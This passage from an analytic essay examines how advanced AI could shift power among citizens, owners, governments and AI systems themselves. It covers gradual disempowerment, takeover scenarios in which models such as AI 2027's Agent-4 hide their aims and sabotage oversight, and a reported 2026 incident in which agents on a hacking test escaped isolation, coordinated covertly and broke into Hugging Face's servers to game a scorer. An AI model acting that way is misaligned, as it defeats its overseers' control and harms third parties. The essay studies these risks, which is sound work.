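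Anthropic's two restrictions happened to protect ordinary people, but a different company might have accepted every lawful use without argument. A government that confronts an AI company may also be protecting its own power rather than its voters. 80,000 Hours warns that stricter government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials.

A merger would have one advantage for voters. They can vote out a president but not a chief executive, so a nationalized AI project would in principle answer to them as no private company does. That advantage lasts as long as elections can change who runs the project. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) expected the Democratic majorities elected in November 2026 to start investigating the AI companies, which had spent two years courting Trump. The companies still needed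 his contracts, but now they also had to worry about Congress. A classified project could limit such scrutiny by briefing only a few members of Congress.

The loosest mergers leave most of these openings in place. Under an accord or an ordinary contract, a company can still sue, its staff can leave for a competitor, and a legislature can pass laws the company opposes. State shareholdings narrow the openings a little because they give the state a stake in the company's success. A joint project or nationalization could close most of them, unless the law creating it required independent inspectors, more than one AI supplier and public limits on surveillance.

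Citizens would have the best chance of winning such terms before a merger, while each side might still want their support against the other. Elites have sometimes extended the vote because rival factions were looking for new supporters. A company and a government in conflict could similarly each offer the public something in return for its support.

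## Could AI systems take power from owners and rulers as well?

Owning AI systems, or having legal authority over them, does not guarantee control over what they do, though a company and a government that compete for control of AI both assume it does. Legal title is a claim that a court will recognize, such as a share certificate or a general's commission. Effective control is the ability to determine what happens. A woman who inherits a shipping company has title to it at once, but if only the managers understand its routes and debts, she will mostly sign what they put in front of her. She can still fire them if she can tell that something is wrong and can find someone better.

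Owners can keep control of human managers by judging their work and replacing those who do it badly. AI managers could take away both safeguards, because owners might be unable to judge their work and every available replacement might be another AI system with the same faults. Owners and rulers would then lose leverage too, though later than everyone else.

### Why owning the machines may not be enough

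The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes an economic case in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that owners could lose power too. He expects humans' share of economic power to shrink even in a slow, peaceful transition where humans start out owning all the capital and live off AI labor, much as aristocrats once lived off their tenants.

Today's owners could lose out as the most valuable kinds of capital change. Most wealth was in land before the Industrial Revolution, but factories and railways then earned far higher returns. The best assets of an AI economy may not exist yet. Owners can't protect themselves by buying a little of everything, because much of the growth happens in new firms, which may finance themselves from their own profits and never need outside investors.

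Owners also can't collect all the value that others create with their property. Suppose a landowner rents a field to a farmer for 100 a year, the most the farmer can pay, but a manufacturer could make 300 on it. The landowner knows nothing about manufacturing, so he asks the manufacturer for 120, and the manufacturer keeps 180. Millidge expects independent AI agents to keep a similar surplus, because human owners would rarely know how much their land or computing power was worth to the agents.

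These small losses add up. If newcomers capture 1 percent of the value in each round of growth and keep all they have captured, the original owners' share halves after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks newcomers probably capture more than half of the value today. If they captured half, the original owners would have less than 1 percent after seven rounds, and faster growth would make the rounds shorter.

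His last reason is that owning companies gives investors only limited control over the people who manage them. Managers think about one company all day, while an investor with shares in hundreds can do little more than prevent the worst abuses. AI managers would know more than human ones, work faster and coordinate better with one another, so humans might pass the practical point of no return while they still owned nearly everything.

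Most of this argument requires AI systems that can keep money, and a commenter on Millidge's essay points out that the law gives them no property rights. Without such rights, whatever the old owners lose goes to other people, such as the founders of new companies. An AI system might get around this by running a company whose human directors approved everything it proposed, but only if the directors had stopped paying attention or could no longer judge the proposals. So Millidge's case depends more on the gap between what owners and managers know than on the arithmetic of growth.

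### What happened to the aristocrats

Millidge's main historical evidence is that landed aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system, yet lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years. Britain is a good test because no revolution took its landowners' estates, and it broadly fits this account. The House of Lords lost its power to veto the budget in 1911, and few people would now say that the aristocracy runs the country.

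The details fit less well. Some landowners moved into the new kinds of capital early. The Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his own mines to Manchester. The Grosvenor family turned fields at the edge of London into Mayfair and Belgravia, and is still among the richest in Britain. Much of the damage to other landowners came from cheap American grain, which cut farm rents from the 1870s, and from inheritance taxes and a wider franchise, rather than from managers quietly taking over their employers' estates.

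Commenters on the essay disagree about the example too. One says the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average. Another replies that people notice the families who survived and forget the French royals and the Qing dynasty. Either way, the history is decent evidence that owners of old capital lose ground to owners of new capital, but little evidence on whether they lose ground to the people who work for them.

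Millidge's claim that feudal landlords captured nearly everything their tenants produced doesn't hold for England after the Black Death of 1348 and 1349, which killed at least a third of the population. Landlords competed for the surviving workers, and wages rose despite a 1351 law meant to hold them down. The peasants gained because the lost workers couldn't be replaced quickly. AI workers should find it harder to bargain for a share of the surplus, because anyone with enough chips can make more of them.

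### How the economy, culture and the state could stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argue that the economy, culture and governments serve people largely because they can't run without them. People also steer all three deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and his colleagues expect that influence to fade gradually once these institutions no longer need people. Their argument does not require AI systems to own anything or plan a takeover.

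In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60 percent of GDP and consumer spending about 70 percent, so the economy consists mostly of people producing things for other people. Companies have strong reasons to replace workers with AI. It can work day and night, companies can copy it at will, and it requires no minimum wage or social security contributions. Automation also speeds up when people expect it. A student who thinks AI will soon do accounting won't train as an accountant, which leaves companies with fewer accountants to hire and more reason to buy the AI.

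People might grow richer for a long time while a shrinking share of the economy served them, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses can outbid them for land and energy. Most economic activity might then go into vast computing projects that serve no human purpose.

That last possibility depends on someone paying for such projects. If people still owned the companies, they could take the profits and spend them on themselves. The projects could be funded if AI managers reinvested the profits for decades and the owners never asked what the money was for. So this part of the account again requires owners who can't, or don't, check what their managers are doing.

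Culture, in the paper's broad sense, includes beliefs and customs as well as art. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, which limited the harm they could do, since an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and discussed most of what people read, an idea could spread without benefiting anyone, or even without anyone believing it.

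The paper's example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers covered it, and these texts became training data for later models. Other companies' models then took on the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and it spread largely because people found it fascinating, so it is only weak evidence of a culture that can continue without people.

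Governments would no longer need citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. The paper adds that AI could make the law harder for people to use. If AI drafted statutes and interpreted them for the courts, citizens might need AI to find out what the law required of them. If politicians also asked it which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law was, they would still sign the bills but decide very little.

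Governments now regulate companies, but companies can also influence governments, so these institutions may not correct one another. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape policy and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one institution can also create one in another. If the government supported everyone out of AI profits, people would depend on a government that no longer needed them. If it policed AI propaganda, it would gain power over what people read. Giving voters more direct power would avoid that, but would leave the government more exposed to whatever AI had persuaded voters to believe.

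### Why leaders might delegate anyway

If one retailer lets AI set prices and order stock in a second, while a competitor waits a day for a manager to approve each decision, the competitor will often have the wrong goods at the wrong price. Its investors can replace the manager, or its customers can go elsewhere. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts the same pressure on governments, because a country that kept people in charge of defense and economic planning could fall behind one that did not. Leaders who refused to delegate to AI would be replaced by others willing to do so.

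A country could still refuse, but its citizens would then keep their influence over a state that mattered less in the world. The paper therefore treats limits on AI as stopgaps unless many countries adopt them together.

Competitive pressure does not always prevail, however. Millidge himself notes that regulation has held back nuclear power and genetic engineering, and he thinks it could do the same for the most autonomous kinds of AI. The pressure to delegate is probably strongest on companies that can lose their customers within months. A large country with its own market and a nuclear deterrent could delegate more slowly than its rivals for quite a long time and still survive.

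The paper mentions elites mostly in passing. It says people might live well on income from capital while their role in economic decisions shrank. It also says rulers would be attracted to AI officials because they don't build up their own power bases as long as somebody controls them. Eventually, politicians as well as citizens could lose control of the main decisions.

These remarks suggest that elites would gain power at first and lose it later. A ruler who has replaced his reluctant soldiers and officials with machines can't call on those people for help if the machines later stop obeying him. The same is true of an owner who has dismissed every human manager.

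### The sudden route

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described slow and sudden ways of losing control in *What failure looks like* (2019). The slow way arises because machine learning works best on goals that are easy to measure. For example, it is easier to train an AI system to get Bob to vote for Alice than to train one to help Bob work out whether he should. Similarly, a system can learn to increase an investor's wealth on paper without increasing his real control over anything. Christiano imagines investors who own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world. Their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded.

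Christiano's sudden route begins with how developers select AI systems, since training keeps whatever performs well. A misaligned system that sought influence for its own ends would also perform well, because doing so would gain it more influence. Developers who reward systems for seeming trustworthy would also reward those that only pretend to be. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would by default.

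These systems would behave well as long as people could recover from their misbehavior. Recovery would become harder as more of the army, the police and the economy ran on AI. Then, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack, many systems could fail or turn on their owners at once. This might involve no violence. A general might give an order and nothing would happen, and any attempt to respond would rely on the same machines.

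Others expect a takeover before AI runs so much of society. In those scenarios, an intelligence explosion inside one company produces a misaligned system that hides its aims until it can overpower everyone. The president and the company's chief executive would then lose power almost as quickly as everyone else.

Slow delegation would also make a sudden takeover easier. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said people couldn't reverse a handover of the world's work to 100 billion AI workers, because those workers would be doing nearly everything and wouldn't want it reversed. They would have the leverage that strikers once had, and their employers would have no one else to hire.

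One commenter on Millidge's essay asks why anyone should worry about AI's share of a capitalist economy when a very powerful AI could abolish capitalism. This is a fair criticism of the gradual account, which describes a period when AI can do most jobs but can't yet overpower the people who own it. Slow drift could determine who holds power if that period lasts 50 years, but if it lasts only two, drift matters mainly because it leaves fewer people able to resist.

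### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. The best outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent Ajeya Cotra, another of its researchers, and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days.

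The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet, but they left messages in a system for installing software and used that system to get online.

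About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task. METR found that they joined anyway because they thought it would help the group cheat and were generally inclined to help their peers.

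METR inferred that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to generate the answers within hours, but they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI owned the models and the computers, but for days it did not control what they did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May. On June 27, a security alert led staff to similar activity, but the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system after it crashed in early July, and the agents had a new message board by July 8. The company did not detect the wider problem until July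 19, the day agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could still stop the tests and lock away the main model. Many of the agents had already stopped on July 12, when their runs ended. So the incident is strong evidence that a developer can temporarily lose control of its AI, but not that AI systems can keep power when people try to take it from them. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards for the tests, and says that the ones in its public products would have flagged the behavior.

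The agents broke into two companies' systems for a test score, a motive that makes the incident look less like a takeover but isn't entirely reassuring. OpenAI found that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might help the group. This resembles the influence-seeking that Christiano described, though the agents seem to have had no larger aim. METR's investigation didn't cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

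### Would obedient advisers notice?

Owners could use AI to monitor AI. A commenter on Millidge's essay argues that if alignment were good enough for this, owners would no longer risk losing power to their AI systems. In the commenter's analogy, aristocrats who held half the capital would have kept their share if half of all industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching them. Human owners with loyal AI managers would be in the same position, and would know as much as any rival.

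This seems right about owners as a group, and it is the best argument against Millidge. *Gradual Disempowerment* offers a partial answer by arguing that every AI system could follow its instructions while society as a whole drifted away from what people wanted. Suppose each newspaper owner tells his AI to win readers, and the public ends up believing nonsense. Loyal advisers could warn all the owners, but any owner who changed course alone would lose readers to the others. The owners would have to agree to change together, and their advisers might help them negotiate. If they failed, nobody would hold the power they lost, including the AI systems.

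Christiano's worry still applies when advisers are only fairly reliable. An owner can check whether his adviser predicted next month's sales correctly, but it is harder to check whether it was honest about where the company was heading. He could consult several advisers, but copies of the same model would probably miss the same problems.

METR's investigation shows how hard such checking already is. Its researchers didn't have time to read all of the about 1,300 transcripts, most of which were extremely long, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The copies made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. One described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. METR found no sign of deliberate lying but was not confident that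 it would have noticed any. Even so, the researchers learned a great deal and were able to recognize that the copies were unreliable.

Millidge proposes allowing AI that handles limited tasks under human instruction, but not AI that pursues long-term aims on its own. He thinks companies have little economic reason to build the second kind. Another commenter disagrees, arguing that an employee who can stick to a long-term goal is worth more than one who can't. OpenAI's technical report supports the commenter by describing persistence as valuable, even though agents that kept trying impossible tasks were a major cause of the break-in.

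Another commenter agreed with Millidge that humans will probably lose their dominance but did not want to prevent it, comparing AI systems to children who may deserve to inherit the future. Someone replied that the more urgent question is whether the AI systems would care about us in return.

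## How does the success or failure of alignment change who gains?

Alignment determines whether AI systems work for people at all. In an interview reported in TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman described two ways AI could go badly wrong. People could cede control to AI systems and never recover it, or one person, company or country could become far too powerful. Solving alignment would largely remove the first danger but could make the second worse, because a would-be dictator needs AI that does what he tells it.

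### One story with two endings

Writers usually describe these two dangers in separate scenarios, which makes them hard to compare. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) tell one story with two endings that diverge at a single vote. They first wrote the disastrous ending, which they found most plausible, and then added a more hopeful one that starts from roughly the same premises.

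By September 2027 in the story, an American company called OpenBrain has built a model, Agent-4, and runs 300,000 copies of it, which do AI research at about 50 times human speed. OpenBrain wanted Agent-4 to follow a written set of goals and rules, but the training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. Agent-4 therefore pursues that success and faster AI progress, and treats everything else, including honesty, as an annoying constraint. Researchers find inconclusive signs that it is sabotaging work that could expose it. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the model, with a Chinese rival only two months behind.

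In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 gives such useful advice that officials almost always follow it, so they keep their titles while Agent-5 makes their decisions. In 2029, the United States and China agree to replace their rival AI systems with a shared one that will supposedly look after both countries, but the two old systems have designed it to serve their own goals. In mid-2030, the shared system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Cotra worries that misaligned AI systems in two real armies could likewise cooperate against both governments, even if the systems had different aims.

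In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Engineers lock the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, and researchers question isolated copies, which contradict one another. The contradictions give the company enough evidence to shut the model down. The company goes back to models that reason in readable English, so that researchers can see which training methods produce the aims they intended. By April 2028 it has Safer-4, a superintelligence that does what the committee wants. The committee now consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president, who has merged the other leading American AI projects into OpenBrain.

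Until 2030, ordinary Americans live in much the same way in both endings. They lose their jobs to AI, but AI systems in government manage the change so well that people are happy to be replaced, and a generous basic income supports them.

An ordinary citizen has no leverage in either ending of AI 2027. In the slowdown ending she survives, but the AI is aligned with the Oversight Committee rather than with her. The superintelligent adviser on her phone tries to answer honestly "except on certain topics," and when OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Safer-4 to the public, it secretly instructs the model to improve public sentiment about AI.

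A citizen's vote still counts in 2028, partly because the committee's members support different candidates and any of them could go to the press if the others used Safer-4 to fix the result. An appendix to *AI 2027* argues that this arrangement can't last. People would eventually realize how much power the committee had and demand it back, and the members would have to surrender it or use AI to end democracy. If they disagreed, some could alert Congress, and control might then spread to more people. If most of them wanted to keep power, Safer-4's successors could help them do so with almost no risk. Kokotajlo and his colleagues find both outcomes plausible. So alignment saves the public's lives, but it moves power from an AI system to between 10 and 20 people, and citizens get a share only if those people disagree or choose to share it.

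The two endings differ in more than alignment, because the slowdown ending also gives one company half of the world's AI computing power, which would by itself strengthen the committee. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say that the slowdown ending rests on optimistic technical assumptions, and they recommend neither ending. A later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), drops the assumption that the company simply shuts Agent-4 down.

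### Whom would an aligned system serve?

Developers who knew how to align an AI system would still have to choose what to align it with. They could aim for obedience to a named person, an organization or the law, or for concern for everyone's good.

If the system obeys a named person, he gains the leverage of everyone it replaces, including the loyalists who helped him take power.

Obedience to an organization benefits whoever controls its procedures. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's rules for its AI at first imply a chain of command that stops at the company's leaders. The committee then rewrites the rules so that its formal orders outrank those of any single leader, the full committee has to approve rule changes, and every member can read what the others have asked the AI to do. These changes sensibly protect the members from one another, but they give the public no protection.

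Such a system can also end up obeying one person, if a chief executive uses his authority to have hidden loyalties to himself built into the next generation of AI. *AI 2027* suggests that this probably wouldn't be illegal, so AI that only followed today's law might comply with the order.

Obedience to the law gives power to the people who write and interpret it, and to voters if they can still replace those people.

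Citizens wouldn't need leverage over an AI that already looked after them, so concern for everyone's good sounds like the best goal for them, but somebody has to decide who counts as "everyone". The committee in *AI 2027* discusses whether it means all humans or only Americans, and mostly avoids answering. Safer-4 later predicts that it will help fill the universe with colonies of Americans and their allies.

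Whoever has permission to correct an AI system's values holds the power. If nobody can correct them, the AI holds it, and an error in its training could be permanent. To avoid that risk, a developer might reasonably choose to make the system obedient, at least until people have much more experience with such systems, but someone would still have to decide whose orders it should take.

### AI that follows the law

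In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. They would require this refusal in the highest-stakes settings, especially government, and for a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

They contrast such systems with "AI henchmen," which obey the law only when breaking it would harm their boss more than it helped him. Suppose an illegal wiretap is worth 100 to a minister but would do him 1,000 in harm if anyone found out. If the chance of discovery is 5 percent, the expected harm is 50, so a henchman installs the wiretap. A law-following system would refuse however small the chance of discovery. A skilled henchman could also lower that chance by hiding what it had done, even from the minister, so that he could truthfully deny knowing about it.

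Fear of prison gives human officials another reason to hesitate before breaking the law, but AI systems have no such fear. American law already expects soldiers to disobey some unlawful orders, and generally keeps convicted felons out of the FBI and the armed forces. O'Keefe and colleagues think AI with comparable powers should meet a comparable standard. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan add that before giving AI agents government power, officials should verify that the agents will obey the law even when told not to.

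Current models can read statutes and court decisions as written, whereas earlier scholars often assumed that programmers would have to translate statutes into code, which works badly for laws that depend on judgment. O'Keefe and his colleagues expect future models to track changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases. The law would place duties on the AI agents themselves without giving them a person's full rights, which Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, describes as legal actorship without legal personhood.

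Law-following AI could also protect people in more ordinary situations than a coup. O'Keefe and his colleagues imagine a prisoner who will suffer permanent damage to his eyesight unless he takes medicine every day for a month. The US Constitution forbids prison officials to withhold treatment out of deliberate indifference to a serious medical need. If an angry guard told a law-following system to skip the doses, it would refuse, whereas an AI henchman would consider how likely the prisoner was to win a lawsuit.

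Cotra's rule that companies must train their models to obey the law would make something similar compulsory. The rule would work well against a chief executive who wants a private army, but less well against a government, which can change the law.

A president with a loyal majority could lengthen his term, grant himself emergency powers and appoint friendly judges. Presidents in several countries have already stayed in office this way. A law-following AI system would enforce the new rules as faithfully as the old ones. For decades, South African officials who arrested Black citizens for lacking the right papers were applying the law. A law-following system in their place would have had no legal reason to refuse, and it might have been worse, because some human officials ignore violations.

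One remedy is to train the system to put the constitution above ordinary statutes, so that a narrow majority couldn't change what the AI will do. The ruler would then target the courts that interpret the constitution. Developers could instead train the system to follow the law as it stood on some date, but then citizens could not repeal a bad law either. *AI 2027* suggests that in a real constitutional crisis, military AI could follow its own best reading of the law or leave the crisis to human soldiers. Following its own reading would give the AI the role of a supreme court, and leaving the crisis to soldiers works only as long as there is still a human army.

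Scholars are still working out the details of law-following AI. More than forty of them met in August 2025 to discuss it, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarize the discussion without claiming a consensus.

Even with this weakness, citizens seem much better off if AI is aligned to the law than to a person or a company. When the law forbids what a ruler wants, he has to seek a new statute instead of just giving an order to an obedient AI. He usually has to do so in public, and people can object while they still have votes. But law-following AI preserves the legal rights that citizens have when it arrives, and does not give them anything new to withhold as leverage.

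### AI that obeys only where someone checks

Alignment could also partly succeed. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain tries to train its models to be honest, but it can tell honest claims from merely convincing ones only in a fairly narrow area where someone can check the answer. One of these models, Agent-4, does most of its work as instructed, because the company would notice if it stopped being useful and would train the behavior away. It holds back on the small fraction of the research that might expose it. OpenBrain's tests are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's daily work, so the model recognizes them and behaves well.

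Monitoring is of limited help. If OpenBrain used 1 percent of its computing power on monitors that needed a tenth as much to run as Agent-4, they could check only about a tenth of what Agent-4 does, and they would be less intelligent than Agent-4.

A president might use AI systems to intercept missiles, process tax returns and advise him on whether a neighboring country is preparing for war. He can see within minutes whether an interception worked, and auditors can recheck a sample of the tax returns, but he may never learn whether the advice was honest. Such AI is reliable enough to replace his gunners and tax clerks, who then lose their leverage over him. But he doesn't gain all the control they lose, because the AI can steer his decisions through advice he can't check. Partial success at alignment could therefore be very bad for citizens, because their ruler would no longer need them and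 might not control the AI that replaced them.

Frontier models in 2026 seem to be in roughly this condition. OpenAI's agents did a lot of useful work, but they also attacked Hugging Face when nobody was watching closely enough. It would be a crime for a person to break into another company's servers, so the agents were not law-following either. Yet O'Keefe and his colleagues had reported in 2025 that leading companies were already instructing their agents to obey the law.

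But OpenAI could still stop them. So alignment in 2026 looks good enough for companies to rely on AI for many tasks, but not for anyone to trust it with an army. One incident can't show how often models misbehave, and it is even weaker evidence about future systems that are much smarter than the people who train them.

### Would a human coup make an AI takeover likelier?

People who seize power with AI have to trust systems they may be unable to check. Readers of Forethought's report on coups disagreed about whether this makes a takeover by the AI systems themselves more likely.

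Some thought a human coup would make an AI takeover less likely. The new ruler could end the race between AI companies in the country, and perhaps the international race too if the country were far enough ahead. A successful coup would also be encouraging evidence about alignment, since AI capable of taking over a country would have done so on someone's orders and then handed that person the power. One reader concluded that if a human takeover is only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, and prevents one, then working to stop coups could do more harm than good.

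Others replied that people plotting to seize power make an AI takeover easier. Most people would oppose the plot, so its leader can't ask many of them to help oversee the AI. An AI system that hands him power may also keep him as a figurehead because other governments would rather deal with a human, and it could remove him later. If the international AI race is close, it continues as recklessly as before.

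Whether a coup would reduce the expected harm depends on how likely the plotters' AI is to keep power for itself. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI takeover counts as a harm of 100 and a human dictatorship as 10, and that without a coup there is a 30 percent chance of an AI takeover. The expected harm without a coup is then 30. If a coup ruled out an AI takeover, the harm would be only 10. But if the plotters' AI had a 30 percent chance of keeping power for itself, the expected harm of the coup would be 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10, or 37. On these figures, a coup makes things worse once that chance exceeds about 22 percent.

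The second group has the better argument, for a reason one of its members gave. A coup leaves a human in charge mainly in worlds where alignment was going well, and an AI takeover was unlikely in those worlds anyway. So human coups mostly replace futures in which neither humans nor AI would have taken over.

Some precautions reduce both the risk of losing control of AI and the risk of concentrated power. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's return to readable reasoning exposes misaligned aims and makes an AI's secret loyalty to a person much harder to hide. More time would help too. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July 2026 proposal for the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown," which would stretch the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year. Its supporters argue that this would reduce both risks, but it would do so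 only if governments used the extra years to build checks on their own power as well as on AI.

### What the assumption does to a forecast

Forecasts of who will hold power often assume that alignment succeeds, and people can drop that assumption when they repeat the number. For example, nonplus's 23 percent chance of rule by fewer than 25 people assumes successful alignment. If superintelligence arrives and alignment has a 70 percent chance of working, the overall figure is 0.7 × 0.23, or about 16 percent. If alignment has a 40 percent chance, it is about 9 percent. Both results count only worlds where alignment succeeds. Two forecasters who agree about coups could still publish very different numbers if they disagree about alignment.

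The table adds the other outcomes, on the simple assumption that failed alignment always leaves AI systems in control.

| Chance that alignment succeeds | Fewer than 25 people in control | AI systems in control | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 9% | 60% | 31% |
| 70% | 16% | 30% | 54% |

Better alignment makes rule by a few people more likely, but it makes control by AI much less likely, so the chance of avoiding both rises. "Neither" includes rule by somewhat larger groups, so it doesn't necessarily mean democracy. It would be a mistake to conclude from the second column alone that alignment research is dangerous, as someone who worries only about dictators might.

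The table also holds the 23 percent fixed, although developers could change it by choosing a different alignment target. Suppose they trained their systems to obey the law rather than the developers' leaders, and this halved the risk of rule by a few people in worlds where alignment succeeds. With a 70 percent chance of success, the overall risk would be about 8 percent, slightly lower than in the row where alignment usually fails.

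## How does the number of competing powers change who gains?

If alignment succeeds, people still decide what AI systems do, but how they treat citizens may depend on how many separate groups are deciding. A state or company that left all its rivals behind could treat citizens however it liked. Several close rivals would each have less freedom, and competition might keep them from abusing people but also from looking after those they no longer needed.

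### How a short lead becomes a big one

Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, L months later, and capability doubles every D months. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D)

A company with a three-month lead has AI systems about 1.2 times as capable as its rival's if capability doubles every year, and 8 times as capable if it doubles every month. One way to measure capability is by how many human researchers a company's AI systems could replace. If the rival's systems could replace 100,000, the leader's could replace about 120,000 with yearly doubling and 800,000 with monthly doubling.

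| Lead | Doubling every year | Doubling every four months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 1.1 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Three months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 8 |
| Six months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 64 |

In this calculation, the leader's lead in time never grows. Its lead in capability grows only because everyone's progress speeds up, as it would in an intelligence explosion. That is why Cotra worries about companies that are now only months apart.

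The gap closes again if progress slows. Suppose the leader's systems double in capability every month for six months and then reach a limit, which the rival's systems reach three months later. The leader is eight times ahead for only three months, so it has to use that time to gain a lasting advantage, perhaps by hacking its rival's data centers or designing a weapon the rival can't match. Power plants and chip factories take years to build today, so a short burst of progress would favor whoever could do the most damage with software alone.

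80,000 Hours describes a slower route, in which one country or company outgrows the rest of the world. Suppose a country with a quarter of world output grew by 30 percent a year while everyone else grew by 3 percent. It would account for half of world output in about five years and 99 percent in about 25. But it would have to keep its technology to itself throughout, while other countries tried to copy it, steal it or threaten war over it. The leader might also be first to claim resources in space, though 80,000 Hours is unsure whether that would bring a lasting advantage.

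### How far ahead is anyone now?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, typically keeping it for about seven weeks.

Those figures understate how long companies stay ahead. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, then OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so the company led for more than six months without a break. But some leads were too small to measure reliably. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 161.0, against 161.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro.

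In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. This measure treats an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if its score is within the margin of error. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. Epoch AI thinks both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best systems.

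Hacking ability probably matters more for seizing power than average performance does, and the gap in hacking ability is somewhat wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months in its previous measurements. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged the same model "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed US models. A six-month lag might be tolerable if capability doubles every year, but if capability doubled every month, the leading models would be 64 times as capable as those six months behind.

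Nobody seems to have pulled decisively ahead in model quality, but computing power is much less evenly spread. A small country could download an open model today, but it couldn't run a million copies. Public rankings would also miss a company that made a breakthrough and stopped releasing its best work. The rankings are therefore poor evidence about whether the race will stay close, though they are good evidence about the race so far.

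### If one power wins

In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the top can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory, including taxation. The agency could be a dictatorship, an AI system or a democratic world government.

A singleton, meaning a single power with no rivals, would have discretion that no government has today. A country that spends heavily on something useless now risks falling behind its neighbors. A singleton could pay for human doctors, human teachers and small farms forever, however inefficient they were, because no competitor would gain from the waste. It could just as easily let people starve. How citizens would fare therefore depends mostly on who controls the singleton and what they want.

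A regime with no rivals might also keep control for a very long time. Past regimes have ended because the ruler died, his successors wanted something else, his officials turned on him or a foreign army invaded. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AI could remove most of these causes. A regime could store its goals digitally in several places and use error correction to restore any copy that changed. AI officials that pursued those goals would not age or retire. If no outside power could attack, such a regime might last for millions of years.

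By this argument, a permanent regime may be possible, but that doesn't mean anyone is likely to build one. The regime would have to be extraordinarily reliable. With a 1 percent chance of collapse each year, it would have an even chance of lasting 69 years, about as long as the Soviet Union did. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the annual risk would have to be less than one in 1.4 million. The ruler would also have to want his present opinions enforced forever, even those he might later have changed. But even a regime that lasted 80 years would outlive most of the adults who saw it begin.

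In Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's account, the world's main powers could set up such a regime by agreement, without one of them defeating the others. Citizens might then get permanent rights if their governments insisted on them, whereas a power that had conquered the others would face nobody able to insist on those rights.

Some scholars expected a single world power even without AI. Wendt (2003) argued in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* that two pressures lead there. Individuals and groups struggle until others recognize them, and war between independent states becomes increasingly destructive. A world state formed partly because citizens demanded recognition should be fairly responsive to them. AI might strengthen the second pressure by giving states more reason to fear war, but remove the first, because people with nothing left to withhold could not force anyone to recognize them.

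### If the rivals stay close

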